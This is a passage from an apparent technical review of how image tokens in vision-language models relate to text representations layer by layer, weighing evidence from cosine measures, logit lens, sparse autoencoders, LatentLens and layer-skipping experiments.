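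They then looked at what each layer computes before adding it to the hidden state. Here image and text were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.45 in the single-task models and 0.58 in LLaVA-1.5-4, and similarity was highest just after attention. Shukor and Cord conclude that each layer moves the two cones slightly closer together, but the hidden states stay apart because each contribution is small compared with what is already there. The explanation is plausible, but these are raw cosines. If attention adds a common component to every token, the similarity inside the layers would be high even for an image and an unrelated caption.

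The two kinds of token also depend on many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord ranked the weights by a score that combines a weight's size with the size of its inputs, and kept the top 70% or the top half. The sets for two image question datasets had an overlap of 0.69 (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one), and the sets for one of those datasets and for plain captions had an overlap of 0.65. Random selections would overlap by 0.54 if each kept 70% of the weights and by 0.33 if each kept half. Large weights also tend to rank highly whatever the input, so some of the overlap above chance is unrelated to images or text. Still, a model pruned with one modality's selection usually lost little performance on another, which would be surprising if images relied on a separate set of weights.

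One of their measures, the best-match cosine between an image and its caption, did rise with depth. It increased most in the middle layers and was highest in the deep ones. It can rise when a few image tokens move closer to a few words, even if the image and text averages remain far apart.

Two later studies find that image and text representations are separate in the early layers, but they disagree about how far into the model the separation persists. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that the two cones merge by the final layers when image tokens enter at the input. They judged this from a three-dimensional projection, and clouds that overlap in three dimensions can still be separate in the full space, which has thousands. *Through the LENS* (2026) divides the hidden states of LLaVA into roughly 8,000 neighbourhoods at each layer and counts those that contain a substantial share of both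 modalities. There were none at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. The patches and text in these mixed neighbourhoods referred to related concepts, but even at layer 29 the mixed neighbourhoods made up only 5.7% of the total.

### Why image tokens change slowly

Text tokens change drastically in the first few layers. Shukor and Cord found that image tokens change much less throughout the model. In the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, an image token's cosine similarity with its input state often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image tokens are especially stable over layers 1 to 10.

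Image tokens may change little in the early layers because the vision encoder has already done most of the processing, which fits the finding that image tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, that image tokens have such large norms that each layer's update changes their direction only slightly.

In most current language models, each block rescales its input to a standard length before computing anything, then adds the result to the original, unscaled hidden state. The size of the addition therefore depends little on the length of the hidden state. If a layer adds a vector of length $C$ at an angle $\phi$ to a hidden state $h$, the hidden state turns by an angle $\theta$, where

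$$\tan\theta=\frac{C\sin\phi}{\|h\|+C\cos\phi}$$

Suppose that the addition has length 1 and is perpendicular to the hidden state. A text token of length 1.08 turns by about 43 degrees, whereas an image token of length 40 turns by 1.4 degrees. These lengths are the averages for LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues measured the tokens as they enter four language models:

| Model | Average length of image tokens after the connector | Average length of text tokens |
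|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 |

The modalities' rates of change differed most in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, as expected from the explanation. A correlation across a handful of models isn't strong evidence, so Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-style models with an extra normalisation layer after the connector, which made image tokens start at about the length of an average word embedding. Image and text tokens then changed at much more similar rates. With Llama 3.2 as the language model, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. The largest gain was eight points on MMLU, which contains no images, so better matching of images with words can't fully explain the improvement.

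They also report a counterexample, Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a learnt vocabulary of visual vectors. These vectors have an average length of 64, compared with 1.38 for the model's text vectors, yet its image and text tokens change at almost the same rate. Excess length can make image tokens change more slowly in LLaVA-style models, but evidently not in every design.

If length accounts for much of the stability, the meaning of image tokens may change even when their vectors hardly do. In the toy example from the previous section, a layer that turned the dog's image vector into the teapot's would replace the concept entirely, but the cosine similarity between input and output would still be 0.96. A similarity of 0.8 with the input state leaves even more room for changes in meaning. To find out whether the early layers do anything important to image tokens, researchers have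 to interfere with those layers and see whether the model's answers change.

### Skipping, swapping and dropping image tokens

The most direct way to test whether image tokens need the early layers is to insert them at a later layer, as *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* does. Skipping the first six layers preserved or slightly improved general performance. Tasks that depend heavily on visual and spatial detail improved notably when image tokens skipped the first five to seven layers, perhaps because those layers disturb spatial information. This is good evidence that image tokens don't need the early layers to become usable, at least in the models tested.

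*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) extends the question to the whole stack, in models from the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families. It first tracks three properties of the image and text tokens at each layer:

- matrix entropy, which is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions
- intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud of vectors
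- curvature, which measures how sharply the path traced by the vectors bends

All three metrics stabilize in the early to middle layers for image tokens but keep changing for text tokens. None of them measures whether image tokens are getting closer to text tokens. For example, rotating the whole cloud of image tokens towards the text tokens would not change its entropy or dimension.

The second experiment in the paper replaces the image tokens' hidden states at one layer with those from an earlier layer. This barely changed answers to questions about images. The same substitution for text tokens did more harm, and in captioning the harm grew with the distance between the two layers. The paper concludes that image states become largely interchangeable once they have stabilised. In a similar experiment, *Process then Retrieve* copied early image states into late layers and found that the distribution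 of outputs stayed almost the same. It takes this as proof of a stronger claim, that image representations undergo little or no transformation.

That doesn't follow, because a swap can also be harmless if nothing reads the swapped states. By the late layers, the text tokens may already have collected what they need from the image. *V-CoLA* (2026) tests this in a 32-layer model that uses a cheaper form of attention in some layers. It deletes all the image tokens after a chosen layer and measures performance on three benchmarks:

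| Image tokens deleted after layer | MME | MMB | SQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 967.3 | 22.6 | 83.7 |
| 12 | 2169.5 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| 24 | 2401.6 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| Never | 2398.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |

The model no longer needs image tokens after layer 24. If other models behave similarly, replacing late image states with early ones will look harmless, and replacing them with random numbers might too. Swaps between early and middle layers are more informative because the text tokens still use the image there. The table also shows that the choice of benchmark matters. Removing the image after layer 1 cuts the MMB score by almost three quarters but the SQA score by only about nine points, presumably because many SQA questions can be answered without looking closely at the picture.

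*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* finds a related dependence on the task. Cutting short the processing of image tokens harmed single-token predictions less than longer outputs. On a dataset of multi-step reasoning problems, severe truncation did more harm when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering than when it answered directly. Within the written reasoning, the description of the image deteriorated most and the opening summary least.

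Further training repaired some of the damage. Truncated models learnt to produce captions close to those of the full model unless the cut came very early. Recovery was much weaker on questions about charts, which require exact values. The paper suggests this is partly because slightly wrong answers get no credit. Another possible reason is that many parts of the network retain a general impression of a scene but not the height of one bar in a chart. Either way, stable image tokens aren't redundant. They can stay almost the same from layer to layer because the text tokens repeatedly attend to them for details.

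So the image tokens that text tokens attend to in the middle layers are often similar to the ones that entered the first layer. If those tokens carry concepts in a form the language model can use, they should correspond to words to some degree in the very early layers.

### From a word to a picture

Wybitul and colleagues looked for this correspondence by starting from a word and searching for a matching picture. Their method has four steps, illustrated here with the target word "dog".

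1. **Compute a vector for the word.** They give the model the word "dog" as if a user had typed it, and take the hidden state at that word's position after layer $\ell$. They centre it by subtracting the average for 100 everyday words.
2. **Compute a vector for the image.** They take the hidden state of every image token after the same layer and subtract the average for a plain grey picture. A weighted average then combines the patches:

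$$r_\ell(I)=\sum_i \alpha_i\left(p_i-b_\ell\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the hidden state of patch $i$, and $b_\ell$ is the grey picture's average. The weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for patches that already resemble the word and for patches near the centre of the image.

3. **Adjust the picture.** Starting from a grey square of 448 by 448 pixels, they change the pixels over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the two vectors.
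4. **Ask another model.** They show the result to GPT-5 and ask it ten times what the picture contains. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, checks whether the answers name the target.

In the third step, a search that can set every pixel freely tends to find adversarial patterns, which are noise that pushes the hidden state in the desired direction without depicting anything. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues build the picture from coarse and fine patterns at once, from 8 by 8 pixels up to full resolution. They also shift the picture at random and add noise before each measurement, so that only features that survive these changes help the search. The fourth step is a further safeguard, because a different model will seldom recognize a dog in a pattern that exploits a quirk of the first.

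Taking the hidden state at the word's own position also matters. A common alternative is to use the last token of a prompt such as "Tell me about dogs", but at layer 1 very little information about dogs would have reached that token.

GPT-5 never receives the word, and the search starts from an image that depicts nothing, so all the information about the target has to come from the word's vector. If the directions that represent concepts in text had no relation to those in images, the search would produce noise or a picture of an unrelated object. A recognisable dog therefore shows that the "dog" direction in text also represents dogs in images, at least roughly.

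Wybitul and colleagues applied the method to over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, from layer 1 to layer 30. When they asked GPT-5 "What animal is in the image?" or the equivalent question for another category, it recognised more than half of the animals from layer 1, along with about 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations. It also recognised emotions fairly well in the early layers, but only around 25% of objects, cities, sports and school subjects. The method failed at almost every layer for famous people, nationalities and tasks such as "translating".

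### How much the pictures prove

The method can only set a lower bound on alignment, so its failures don't show that Gemma 3 represents these concepts differently in images and text. Einstein's face may require finer detail than the search can produce, GPT-5 may refuse to name a real person from a face, and it's hard to say what a picture of "Czech" should look like. The recognition rates therefore don't measure how much alignment exists at each layer.

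The successes should also be discounted somewhat. When the question didn't name the category, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45% for layers 1 and 5. Objects reached 25% in those layers and activities 15% in layer 1, while most other categories had rates near zero. Wybitul and colleagues argue that a hint merely helps GPT-5 interpret a blurry picture, and that there are too many possible answers for chance to explain the rates. This is convincing for animals, but much less so for seasons. Random guessing among the four seasons would score about 25%, and the 70% rate comes from just those four concepts. GPT-5 might also guess spring just from a green blur.

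Even the animal results come from just ten concepts, so they are noisy. At layers 25 and 30, for example, GPT-5 recognised animals more often without a hint (35–40%) than with one (15–25%), although a hint should make the task easier.

From layer 1 onwards, the search sometimes produced letters spelling out a description of the target instead of a drawing of it. This is still a striking form of alignment, since a picture of a word and the typed word enter the model by entirely different routes, but it differs from alignment between a dog's appearance and the word "dog". Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many pictures relied on writing, but they note that successful pictures of objects and cities often did when GPT-5 had no hint. The animal pictures are again the best evidence, because the published examples show recognisable animals.

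A more basic limitation is that the method searches, for each word, for an image as similar to it as possible, and the similarity it reaches may be far higher than that of any photograph. Finding one peculiar picture that matches "dog" at layer 1 doesn't guarantee that ordinary photographs of dogs match it too.

Wybitul and colleagues partly answer this with real photographs. They computed the vectors for "apple" and "orange" at every layer and compared them with 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of random noise, this time weighting all patches equally. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, the vector for "apple" was more similar to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, and the reverse was true for "orange". In each case, a permutation test showed that shuffled labels would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time.

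The check shows that the effect isn't limited to artificial pictures, but it doesn't show what kind of information the vectors share. Apples and oranges usually differ in colour, and "orange" is also the name of a colour, so a model that matched only colours might pass. The absolute similarities rose and fell sharply between layers, were sometimes negative, and had different scales for the two fruits, so only the comparison between matching and mismatched photographs is very informative.

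The vision encoder and the connector have already processed the image before layer 1, so the early alignment probably arises before that layer rather than in it. Wybitul and colleagues trace the alignment to the training of the combined model, during which the encoder stayed frozen. Merullo and colleagues' earlier results with a single linear layer suggest that little conversion might be necessary, especially if the encoder has learnt from captions.

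### The collapse in Gemma 3

In Gemma 3, recognition fell to almost nothing at layers 15 and 20, even for animals, and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. If alignment simply grew with depth, recognition should have improved in the middle layers. The drop is a problem for both sides of the debate, because layers 15 and 20 are where image and text representations are usually expected to be most alike.

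The photographs of fruit showed the same anomaly. Between roughly layers 15 and 22, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were both more similar to random noise than to photographs of either fruit. The two experiments agree, so it is unlikely that the search merely got stuck. Wybitul and colleagues used one set of settings for layers 10 to 25 and another for layers 1, 5 and 30, so a change of settings can't explain the sharp drop between layers 10 and 15.

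Other evidence suggests that averaging hides information that is still present, because individual patches can stay aligned with a word even when the average of all patches does not. When Wybitul and colleagues compared each word with its single most similar patch instead of the average patch, apples again matched "apple" and oranges matched "orange" at every layer of Gemma 3, though the margin was narrow in the middle layers.

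They also repeated the search with a plain average in place of the weighted one. The collapse remained, which they take as a sign that it reflects how Gemma 3 processes images rather than how they combined the patches. The test is weaker than it looks, because of how the weights work:

$$\alpha_i\propto\exp\left(\frac{s_i+\log g_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the patch's cosine similarity with the word, $g_i$ is larger for patches near the centre, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the average favour the patches most similar to the word more strongly. At layer 1, $\tau$ was 0.005, so if two patches are equally central, one with a similarity 0.05 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. At layers 15 and 20, $\tau$ was 0.5, and the same difference gives only 1.1 times the weight. Apart from the preference for the centre, the original method was already close to a plain average at layers 15 and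 20, where it failed. A search that concentrated on the most similar patches at those layers would be a better test.

The collapse didn't occur in InternVL 3 8B, though Wybitul and colleagues tested only animals on this model. Its pictures remained highly recognisable in the middle layers. Its similarities with the fruit photographs also varied more smoothly with depth, and matching photographs scored higher at every layer, whether the comparison used the average patch or the best one. Both models are adapter-based, so that design doesn't explain the difference, and the paper offers no firm explanation. Two models are too few to tell which one is the exception.

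Where alignment appears to peak in Gemma 3 therefore depends on the measure. When patches are averaged, the middle layers look like the worst place to find shared concepts, but the best patch shows some alignment at every layer. Early alignment is the more robust result because it appears in both models and with both measures.

### An offset and a shared direction

Image tokens can be nearly perpendicular to every word and still share directions with words, mostly because of centring. Shukor and Cord compared raw averages, whereas Wybitul and colleagues first subtracted a baseline from each modality. In the toy example, subtracting the baselines alone raised the similarity of the dog pair from 0.04 to 1.

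This explanation works in real networks only if the offset is reasonably separate from the directions that carry concepts. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) measured the offset in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using encoders such as CLIP. A single direction, estimated from one part of the data, accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and average text in the rest. That direction alone separated images from text perfectly. The remaining thousand or so dimensions therefore contained little of the average difference between modalities and were available for concepts. The result shows that a large gap can occupy very little of the space, although these encoders sit outside the language model, whose hidden states may not separate the offset as cleanly.

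Centring also removes any indication of how large the shared part is, and a weak correspondence can pass a test that compares only direction. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) gives a better idea of the strength. It builds one set of concept vectors from image tokens and another from text, then checks whether each image vector's nearest text vector stands for the same concept. The two sets align better than chance from the early layers on, but the nearest text vector is the right one for only 4% of concepts at layer 13, compared with 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. By this stricter standard, early alignment is too weak to identify most concepts, and much of the convergence happens later.

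The same study tested whether the model can use a text direction at an image position. The researchers added a word's concept vector to the hidden states of the 256 image tokens and asked the model to report what it saw or thought of. It never named the concept, at any layer or strength. At early layers and high strengths, it reported an injected thought in about half of the trials, but a random vector had the same effect. Sharing a direction with text is evidently not enough to make an image token interchangeable with a word. The offset, the greater length of image token vectors or some other feature of a real image may determine how later layers process them, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

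## Reading image tokens through the model's text representations

Wybitul and colleagues searched for a picture to match a given word, while other researchers take an ordinary photograph and find the text that each image token most resembles. If the token for a patch of a dog's ear is matched to "dog" or "furry", it has something in common with the model's representation of that word. The results depend on where in the model the text representations come from. The logit lens uses the output matrix at the end of the model, and its matches are best near the last layers. Sparse autoencoders describe text from the same layer as the image token, and their matches stabilize about two-thirds of the way through the layers. LatentLens searches text representations from several layers and finds matches from the input onwards.

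### Decoding patches with the output matrix

The logit lens applies the output matrix to the hidden state $h_i^l$ at any position and layer:

$$p_i^l=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^l)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before it, and $p_i^l$ gives a probability for each vocabulary entry. The most probable entry serves as the description of the patch.

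Neo and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They counted how many of an object's patches decoded to the object's name at each layer, and picked the layer with the highest count for each photograph. At that layer, an average of 23.7% of the patches decoded correctly. The layer's position averaged 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the share was 6.5% and the average position was 25.1 of 29. These positions are roughly 0.8 and 0.9 of the way through the two models.

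The shares are low partly because the count is strict. Patches of a patterned sweater decoded to the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond", and patches of a child's face decoded to "look" and the beginning of "gaze". All of these count as failures if the label is "person". But choosing the best layer separately for each photograph inflates the shares, since no single layer could have a higher average.

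It is surprising that the method works at all, because training never requires an image token to predict a word. Neo and colleagues suggest that language models build their predictions by gradually promoting concepts from the vocabulary, and that this process carries over to image tokens.

In the examples in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches of a plate decoded to nothing informative in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. Such words appeared at different depths for different objects, even with a single method applied to a single model.

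### Why the logit lens favours late layers

During training, the output matrix receives hidden states only from the last layer, so it can detect a concept only in the form that layer gives it. Suppose the middle layers represent "dog" as (1, 0), and the last few layers turn this into (0, 1), which is where the output matrix detects it. An image patch of a dog could match the model's vector for "dog" perfectly in the middle layers, yet the logit lens would give "dog" a score of zero. Venhoff and colleagues therefore argue that the logit lens can miss concepts in the layers where image and text representations start to become similar.

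The model also uses the last layer's hidden states to predict the next word, which may differ from the content of the current position. Krojer and colleagues give the example of a picture containing the written word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch" for the patch with that word, but the logit lens could return "es" or "potato", which could follow "couch" in text.

Even in late layers, a component that many hidden states share can hide the concept in an image patch. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) decoded patches at layers 26 to 28 and got commas, articles and prepositions. After it removed a direction common to text representations, the patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

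In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the logit lens misses early content. They looked for the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that let a model read text in images. They printed random words on photographs, had four models transcribe them, and scored each head by how strongly its output favoured the right word. Most of the best heads were in late layers. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with an average, the models could no longer transcribe the words.

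A head that attends to a position multiplies the hidden state there by two of its own matrices, $W_V$ and then $W_O$. Feucht and colleagues added up these products over the selected heads and inserted the sum before the logit lens:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(L\,h)\right),\qquad L=\sum_{\mathrm{heads}} W_O W_V$$

With this extra matrix, patches without any writing became readable at the input. In Molmo2-7B, an outdoor photograph produced words such as "clouds", "grass" and "concrete" at layer 0, where the plain logit lens produced unrelated fragments. At every layer, the highest probability of an object's name across all patches almost perfectly separated photographs that contained the object from those that didn't. The plain logit lens also separated them to some extent in the early layers of the Qwen models, but the probabilities were so small that someone looking only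 at the top word would probably have missed it.

The late peak therefore comes largely from the lens. A single linear map, $L$, built from weights the model already has, can turn image tokens at the input into words. This doesn't mean that the tokens already look like words, because $L$ changes them before the comparison.

The share of image tokens that appear interpretable depends on the map used to read them. Krojer and colleagues tested the tuned lens, which trains a separate correction for each layer so that its output matches the model's final output at the same position. Compared with the plain logit lens, its effect on the share of interpretable image tokens ranged from a gain of 1.8 percentage points to a loss of 9.1 across four models. The correction probably has the wrong target, because training doesn't shape the model's final output at image positions. Even a perfect imitation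 of that output might not describe the patch.

### Dictionaries learnt from text

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a separate dictionary for each layer, so they don't need the output matrix. An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state into activations for thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one fixed vector per feature and adds up the vectors of the active features to rebuild the hidden state. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features. If the training data are all text, the features describe how the language model represents text at that layer.

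In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a 26-layer language model from Google, through a single trained matrix. Both networks stayed frozen, so the language model kept its original text representations and existing SAEs could serve as a fixed reference. The combined model was usable but limited, scoring 39.6% on GQA, a test of answering questions about images, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

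The study measured the fit between image tokens and the text features in three ways. The first is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between an image token and its rebuilt version:

$$E_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|h_i^l-\mathrm{SAE}_l(h_i^l)\right\|^2$$

The second is the fraction of features that an image token activates:

$$S_l=\frac{1}{N\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|z_i^l\right\|_0$$

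where $d$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $\|z_i^l\|_0$ counts the active ones. A token that doesn't fit the dictionary tends to activate many features and still come out badly. For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues ran the SAEs on text-only prompts that stated the relevant facts about the image in words.

The third measure tests whether the active features relate to the image. Each feature has a short description based on the texts that activate it. The researchers discarded features that were active too often to be informative, took the three strongest remaining features across all image tokens, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

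All three measures settled at around layer 18, a normalised depth of 0.69. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that point. The description match is the best evidence for this, because vector length can affect the other two measures. If one vector is ten times as long as another and the SAE reconstructs both with the same relative accuracy, the longer one has a hundred times the reconstruction error. Li and colleagues found that image token vectors are much longer than text token vectors in several models, so a high error in early layers could partly reflect length rather than unfamiliar content. Extra length can also push weakly active features above their thresholds and make the token look less sparse.

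In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with three encoders and three language models. Late alignment appeared again in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but never in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the image tokens had high errors and activated too many features in every layer, and the description match stayed low.

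Yet the Llama model answered questions about images about as well as the smaller Gemma model. With CLIP as the encoder, Llama scored 41.3% on GQA and Gemma scored 43.0%. A language model can evidently use image tokens that never fit its text dictionary, so the late fit in Gemma may not be the step that makes images usable to that model.

The layer at which image tokens fit the text dictionaries depends on how the connector was trained, even when the language model is frozen. Kravets and colleagues trained more connectors with an added penalty, the SAE reconstruction error of the image tokens in the first five layers. With these connectors, image tokens fitted the dictionaries from the first layer in both Gemma and Llama. For the smaller Gemma model with DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, the description match roughly tripled on average. Llama improved on most benchmarks, while the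 effect on Gemma was mixed.

### Searching text in context

Krojer and colleagues compare image tokens with the hidden states of words inside sentences. In "a brown dog with a floppy ear", the hidden state at "ear" also carries information about the dog, which the entry for "ear" in the embedding matrix cannot. Their method, LatentLens, works as follows:

1. Run about three million short image descriptions through the language model.
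2. Store hidden states from eight layers, with up to 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between an image token and all the stored vectors, whichever layer they come from.
4. Return the five most similar, together with the phrases they occur in.

GPT-5 then receives the photograph with a box around the patch and its neighbours, along with the five matching words. It counts the image token as interpretable if at least one word names something in the box, describes a related idea, or refers to something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers also judged 1,020 cases, and GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 84% of them.

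The researchers applied LatentLens to 15 models. They built nine of these by training connectors between three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) and three frozen image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images with text. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% using the nearest entries in the input embedding matrix and 24% using the logit lens.

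The two older methods gave very different results for the three language models:

| Language model | Input embeddings | Logit lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% from the input onwards | Below 25% early, 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 | Mostly 60–85%, about 53% at the last layer in some cases |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50% | Below 25% early, large late rise only with CLIP | Mostly 60–85% |
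| Qwen2-7B | Below 20% | Below 25% early, large late rise with CLIP and DINOv2 | Mostly 60–85% |

Many image tokens appear to enter OLMo as recognisable words when read with input embeddings, but almost none appear to do so in Qwen2. Most of this difference disappears with LatentLens.

The judge is lenient, so the 68% figure should be compared with a baseline. After only 100 of 12,000 training steps, about 12% of image tokens in OLMo with CLIP counted as interpretable. A more demanding baseline used the same two networks with a connector trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. About 38% of its image tokens still counted as interpretable, but they matched the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The caption-trained version scored 72%, which is much higher, though vague matches evidently raise the score considerably.

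Most details of the training made little difference. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed the score by 0.2 points, and training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5. The result also held for DINOv2, which was trained without text, so an encoder doesn't need to learn from text for its image tokens to resemble text in context, as long as the connector learns from captions.

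### Hub neighbours

LatentLens originally worked less well on some of the existing models. It averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Scores for these last two models and for Qwen2-VL-7B also dropped sharply at some depths. Taken at face value, the drops would mean that image tokens lose their resemblance to text partway through the model and then regain it.

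In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to hub neighbours, a few text vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens regardless of what the image showed. This can happen in the toy example if we add a text vector (0, 0, 3, 4), which contains no concept but lies partly in the direction that all image vectors share. Its cosine similarity with the dog photograph is 0.59, compared with 0.04 for "dog", and it is also the nearest neighbour of the teapot and the sofa.

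Z-scoring fixed this by centring each dimension and dividing it by its standard deviation, separately for image and text. Afterwards, roughly 50% to 80% of image tokens were interpretable at every layer in all three models. In the toy example, centring alone is enough, because it reduces the hub's similarity with the dog photograph to 0 and raises the similarity of "dog" with the photograph to 1. The update doesn't separate the effects of centring and division in the real models.

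Feucht and colleagues had already found signs of this problem. When they ran LatentLens on Qwen3-VL-8B, some of the nearest neighbours in the middle layers were blank spaces with high similarity, so they searched 32 neighbours and kept the first five real words. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, they found the same drop in the early and middle layers, but their own lens scored an average of 40.5 points higher than LatentLens across layers. The image tokens still held the content that the nearest-neighbour search had missed.

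### The mid-layer leap

LatentLens records which layer each matching text vector comes from. Image tokens at the input tend to match text vectors from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, which Krojer and colleagues call the mid-layer leap.

The pattern after the input depended on the model. In OLMo with SigLIP, input image tokens mostly matched text from layer 8, and from that layer onwards, image tokens matched text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, image tokens at every layer were closest to text from layer 16, and those in the Llama 3 models also tended to match text from the same layer throughout. All six existing models also showed a leap at the input, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it went only to layer 4, and image tokens matched text from their own layer from layer 1 onwards.

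The proposed explanation is that image tokens already carry context from the vision encoder when they enter the language model, whereas words gain context inside it. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* supports this with a different probing method, which also shows that the informative image tokens align best with middle-layer representations. The finding that image tokens can skip several early layers is also consistent with this explanation.

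The constant-layer pattern could arise simply because text vectors from layer 16 occupy the region closest to the image tokens, much as a hub does. These comparisons use raw cosines, which don't correct for this. The matching words are relevant to the picture, so concepts influence which text vector is closest, but they may not determine which layer it comes from. Repeating the search after centring each layer's text vectors separately would help to settle this.

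### Can a layer offset reconcile the results?

The leap suggests an explanation for why some studies find alignment at the input and others only much later. It is an inference from these results, and none of the studies tested it directly. Suppose that an image token for a dog hardly changes as it passes through the layers, while the hidden state for the word "dog" turns towards it and then away again:

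| Layer | Angle between the word and the image token | Same-layer cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80° | 0.17 |
| 6 | 40° | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 24 | 40° | 0.77 |

A same-layer comparison would show alignment growing until layer 12, although only the word's representation has changed. A search across all layers would find a perfect match at every depth, always with text from layer 12. Qwen2 with SigLIP behaves this way. The same pattern could also explain part of the SAE result, because each SAE was trained on text from its own layer. An image token that resembles middle-layer text would fit the layer 1 dictionary poorly and a later one better, even if the token stayed the same.

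To test whether the offset is the main cause, one must first correct for differences in vector length, then apply the SAEs from all 26 layers to the image tokens at Gemma's input. If the offset is the main cause, an SAE from a later layer should already fit these tokens. If none of the SAEs fit, the language model must have changed the image tokens before they matched at layer 18.

The offset can't explain everything. The logit lens uses the same output matrix at every layer, so an image token that never changed would decode equally badly throughout. In LLaVA-1.5, decoding improves with depth, so the later layers must move at least some image tokens towards the output format. This is compatible with the slow change described earlier, which was most pronounced in the early and middle layers.

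The depths don't match exactly either. Layers 8 to 16 correspond to normalised depths of 0.25 to 0.5 in a 32-layer model, but the SAE measures settled at 0.69. The two studies used different language models, and fitting a dictionary well may require more than being near some text vector. The SAE results for Llama are harder to reconcile with LatentLens. If Llama 3.1 behaved like Llama 3 in the LatentLens study, its image tokens should fit at least the dictionaries from the middle layers, but they fit none.

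The length of the image token vectors may be part of the reason. Krojer and colleagues found image tokens with lengths above 100,000 in some of their models based on Llama 3 and Qwen2, while those in OLMo reached only about 1,000. Length affects reconstruction error but not cosine similarity. But lengthening a vector should mostly preserve the order of its strongest features, so length alone is unlikely to explain why the feature descriptions also failed to match the pictures. The studies also used different connectors and training data.

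Two further results show that image tokens do not always pass through the model unchanged. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was also trained on images, the cosine similarity between image tokens and their input state fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the model's layers. In OLMo with CLIP, 67% of image tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1 after 1,000 training steps, but only 17% were in the deeper layers, which caught up by step 6,000. If the image tokens had passed through unchanged, text representations from several layers could have matched them at every depth from the start.

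In Gemma 3, the same-layer comparison by Wybitul and colleagues succeeded at layer 1 and failed at layers 15 and 20, which is the opposite of what an offset predicts. Their search for an unusually good picture might explain the early success, but not the later failures.

A layer offset could therefore plausibly cause same-layer measures to underestimate early alignment, particularly when the language model is frozen. This explanation fits less well when training has changed the language model, and it doesn't explain why the logit lens doesn't succeed until late layers.

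### Does the model use what the lenses find?

GPT-5 can correctly label "clocks" as a description of a patch of a tower even if the model under study never uses that match. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish whether such matches affect the model's answers. They tried deleting 30% of either the interpretable or the uninterpretable image tokens, but some language models behaved strangely, and the team judged the results too preliminary to publish.

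Their comparison of encoders also indicates that more interpretable image tokens don't guarantee better captions. Models with DINOv2 had image tokens about as interpretable as the others, but their captions scored only 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for models with CLIP and SigLIP.

Some readable content seems to have no effect. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found that background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the objects. Removing the information from those image tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions.

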